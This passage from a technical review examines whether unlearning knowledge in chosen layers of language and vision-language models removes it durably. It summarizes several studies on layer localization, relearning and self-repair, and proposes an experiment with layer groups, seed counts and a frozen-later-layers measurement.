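Two experiments planted new knowledge in weights the researchers chose, so they didn't have to rely on a score to find it. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B facts about fictitious authors. Each MLP in these models adds a weighted sum of vectors to the residual stream, and the vectors are the same for every input. The researchers taught the facts by training only a random 10% of these vectors, then tried to remove them by training either the same vectors or a different random 10%.

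The two choices gave almost the same balance between forgetting the target facts and keeping the others. This held for four unlearning methods, each run with five random seeds, and all p-values were above 0.3. In a further test, training the other vectors could also reproduce the layer outputs of a model that had never learned the facts. An update can therefore compensate for knowledge stored in frozen weights, just as C can cancel A's output.

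In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge stays hidden. They planted personal details of invented people in known weights of models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. After unlearning, they trained the models to answer questions about other people and tried 200 times to extract the supposedly forgotten details.

The model leaked the fewest email addresses after an update restricted to the weights that stored the personal details. For numerical details such as phone numbers, this update tied with SimNPO, a method that can change all the weights. SimNPO had initially removed the email addresses about as well, but its changes were barely concentrated in the weights that stored the details. Under SimNPO, a weight that stored the details had a 51.5% chance of scoring as more strongly modified than one that did not, compared with 91.5% under the restricted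 update.

These results are compatible with those of Lee and colleagues. The location of an update may matter little for the immediate result but more for how long that result lasts. The evidence is only moderate, because the restricted update also used a different training objective from SimNPO. A random set of weights trained with the same objective would be a better comparison.

*Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) also supports the distinction. It identified parameter vectors that encode particular concepts and found that existing unlearning methods barely changed them. These methods mostly suppressed the vectors' activity when the model ran, whereas ablating the vectors themselves removed the associated knowledge.

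But changing the chosen location does not guarantee erasure. In image classifiers, *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) trained only the early layers, which hold about a quarter of the parameters, and froze the rest. The classifiers stopped predicting the target class, but a probe could still distinguish it from the others. The same happened with updates to later layers.

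Erased knowledge can return without retraining on it. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) removed a fact about the Eiffel Tower from Qwen2-0.5B and then removed two unrelated facts. After the later removals, the first fact's negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigns the fact a higher probability, fell from 8.91 to 4.85. It was 0.05 before any removal, so only part of the knowledge returned. This resembles cases where removing one component reveals another's role, but the measurements do not show that self-repair caused it.

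#### High- and low-scoring layers under equal budgets

In *Where Identity Lives*, Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) compared layers with different scores more directly. They trained vision-language models to forget personal facts about people in photographs. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they ranked the MLPs in 28 layers by causal tracing and trained equal-sized sets from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, plus a random set, with seven layers each by default. The table shows how often the model still gave a correct fact.

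| Parts trained | People to forget (%) | Other people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 83.4 |
| Whole language model | 60.0 | 73.5 |
| Top MLPs | 50.0 | 76.8 |
| Middle MLPs | 66.0 | 72.3 |
| Bottom MLPs | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Random MLPs | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Top attention layers | 74.0 | 76.5 |

The top MLPs did better than the middle ones on both measures. Updating the bottom and random sets damaged the model so badly that their low scores do not count as successful forgetting. A learning rate too high for those layers or a single sensitive layer in each set could explain the damage. Ko and colleagues used one seed for all their experiments, so the random result also depends on the particular training run and the layers drawn.

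The attention layers had a strong causal-tracing effect, but training them removed little knowledge, so a high score alone is not a reliable guide to which layers to update. In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the researchers copied weights from a model that contained knowledge about the people into one that did not. MLP weights alone restored about 79% of what the MLP and attention weights restored together, and attention weights alone restored 58%. Since these shares add up to more than 100%, the two kinds of layer appear partly redundant. An update to attention alone could therefore leave enough knowledge in the MLPs for the model to keep using it.

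Ko and colleagues also retrained their models on some of the forgotten people and tested them on the rest. Models unlearned with the full method, which trains the top MLPs and adds a loss to preserve descriptions of the images, recovered 2.3 percentage points on average. Models unlearned in all layers without that loss recovered 8.7. The two methods differ in both the layers and the loss, so the comparison does not show how much the choice of layers contributed.

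### An experiment that would isolate self-repair

An engineer could test this directly by training the same model on behaviours with different amounts of compensation. They could use the earlier scoring procedure to find one behaviour for which single and joint scores lead to clearly different choices of layers, and another for which interactions are weak. For each behaviour, they would train on one task that strengthens it and one that removes it.

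The four groups proposed earlier (single score, corrected score, random and low-scoring) could each contain eight layers of a 32-layer model, with the same LoRA ranks and trainable matrices. The corrected score group would contain the eight layers with the largest joint effect, and the random group would be redrawn for each run.

The removal task should use noising scores and the strengthening task should use denoising scores, with single-layer and joint versions of each. Depth could still distort the comparison, because early layers affect more of the model and have more layers after them to compensate. A second group of random layers, matched in depth to the jointly selected ones, would help separate the effect of depth from that of the selection method.

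Every group needs its own learning-rate search, scored on validation data. Researchers should compare groups at the same level of general ability, for example when each model retains 95% of its original score on unrelated tests. Otherwise, a group could appear better at removal because its update did more damage.

Five seeds per group might not be enough. In the sycophancy experiment on Llama-2-13B, results for random heads varied by about 7.4 points between draws. With that much variation in both groups, the standard error of a difference would be $7.4\sqrt{2/5} = 4.7$ points, so only differences above about 9 points would be reasonably clear. Twenty seeds per group would lower this threshold to about 5 points.

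The researchers would then measure:

1. the target behaviour, on the training format and on differently worded questions;
2. side effects on related knowledge and general ability;
3. persistence after training on unrelated data, and after retraining on half of the removed examples with the other half held out.

Where possible, the last test should include a reference model that never learned the removed examples. Even that model may learn some of them during retraining. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) found that unlearned models whose internal features differed more from those of such a reference also behaved less like it after partial relearning.

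These outcomes would show which layers work best, but a further measurement is needed to establish why. After each update, the researchers should run the model once normally and once with the untrained later layers frozen at the outputs they had before training:

$$\text{repair after update} = Y_{\text{updated}} - Y_{\text{updated, later layers frozen}}$$

If an update silences A in the invented model, the logit is 4 in the normal run and 1 in the frozen run, so later layers restore 3. In a real model, a positive difference (normal minus frozen) on a removal task would show that the untrained layers counteract the update. Freezing only the suspected backups would show how much of this effect comes from them.

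Self-repair would be a likely explanation for the joint selection's advantage over the single-score selection if that advantage appeared mainly on the behaviour with strong compensation, and if the frozen layers counteracted updates to the single-score layers more than updates to the jointly selected ones. If the advantage were the same on both behaviours, another property of the jointly selected layers would be a better explanation. If random layers did just as well in every test, including persistence, even an accurate correction for self-repair would be of little use for choosing where to train.
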